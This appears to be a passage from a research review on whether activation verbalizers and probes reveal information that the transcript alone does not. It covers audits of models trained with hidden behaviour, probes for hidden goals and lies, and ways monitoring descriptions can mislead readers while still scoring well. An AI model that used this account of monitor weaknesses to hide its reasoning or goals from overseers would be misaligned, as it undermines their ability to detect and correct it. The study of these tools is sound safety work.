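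Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this control on two verbalization methods, Patchscopes and LIT. The tests asked for facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country it mentioned. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT was right 64% of the time, the same as Llama given only the text and the question, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the text-only control was right 68% of the time, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

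The team also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. When an ordinary Llama answered the questions from these imperfect reconstructions, it again averaged 64%. The verbalizers could therefore be recovering the text and answering from their own knowledge.

To test knowledge that only the target had, the researchers fine-tuned it on facts about invented people. When these facts followed stereotypes associated with the people's names, LIT identified their country of origin 72% of the time. They then shuffled the facts among the people and trained another target, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Verbalizers failed completely when the facts themselves were made up.

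In the reverse test, the verbalizer had learned about the invented people but the target had not. LIT gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained them. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. The failures on shuffled and invented facts are also hard to attribute to the verbalizer alone, because a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 18% to 38% in a similar test. The facts may not have been easy to extract by any method.

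*Would this change your answer?* tested more recent tools on its questions about edits. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits on Gemma 3 27B with an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone. It scored 0.810 with access to an activation oracle, 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, and 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. These descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

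The researchers contrast this with earlier audits of models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviour, where such tools helped. If developers train a secret word into a model, the word may show up in the model's activations without appearing in the prompt, and an auditor can look for such anomalies. The evidence from those audits is less settled, however. The researchers count AuditBench among the successes, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report that such tools did not help an AI auditor there.

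#### Truths about the transcript and about the processing

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes facts that the transcript settles from facts about how the model processed it. "The user asks about trademarks" is a fact of the first kind, while "the hint caused the answer" is a fact about processing. The distinction resembles that between labels set by the text and labels set by the model, and Denamganaï describes it in terms of mutual information:

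$$I(Y;H \mid \theta) = I(Y;T \mid \theta)$$

For an observer who already has the transcript so far, a model's activations can add evidence about whether a statement is true only if the observer lacks the model's weights. The activations carry information about those weights, such as a disposition that fine-tuning put there. A probe for a hidden goal relies on this information.

Denamganaï tested facts about the transcript by asking a language model to pick the true statement about a conversation from a list that included false versions with one or two details changed. The model can guess some answers from the list alone, so the score measures how much of the remaining gap to a perfect result the evidence closes. An autoencoder's description closed 12% of that gap for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while the transcript closed 92% to 100%.

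These autoencoders learn to describe an activation so that a second model can reconstruct it from the description, and developers usually judge them by how good the reconstruction is. Denamganaï proves that this score cannot guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. If the describing model swapped the meanings of "trademark" and "copyright" and the reconstructing model learned the same swap, the descriptions would mislead every human reader without changing the score.

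The fact about processing was whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï checked this by running the model without the hint. A linear probe found this information in both models' activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint and revealed little about its effect. A verbalizer's failure to mention a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent. The probe's success does not yet show that the information was private, because a probe on another model might also predict when a hint changes an answer.

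### Privileged access without introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. A model that classifies a film review uses its representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody would say it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation, as Binder and colleagues describe it, involves privileged access. But a model that works out its answer and reads off the second character need not represent anything about how it produced the answer.

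Singh and colleagues found that a model's apparent self-knowledge can come largely from reading the text. Ji-An and colleagues had trained a probe to separate ethical from unethical actions, then asked Llama to predict the probe's output on new sentences from examples in its prompt. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction in Llama's activations, but the direction had no obvious meaning, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In the original test, Llama had probably been judging the ethics of the sentences. Llama may still have access to the new direction, which could just be hard to learn from a few examples.

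Another of their checks concerns belief directly. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured how strongly a model favoured what it had learned, such as "Paris" as the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as "Rome". Singh and colleagues sorted these results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Llama 3 70B reached 46% accuracy for the strength of the learned answer and 54% for the strength of the false one. Probes that received only the input embeddings of "Paris" and "Rome" reached 49% and 57%. These probes had far more training examples, but their scores show that much about which belief will dominate can be predicted from the two names alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how common the names are.

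They also examined experiments in which a model has to report whether researchers have altered its activations. The prompt looks the same either way, so success does require privileged access. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both detected some alterations and rarely reported one when nothing had happened. The team then left the activations untouched but told the models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported that their activations had been altered. When the team added a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from manipulation of the activations.

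The models therefore seem to have detected that something was unusual, not that someone had changed their activations. A lie probe could make the same mistake if the target model's activations become unusual when it lies. The probe might beat every reader probe and still flag honest answers given in equally unusual situations, so researchers need to include such answers in the test.
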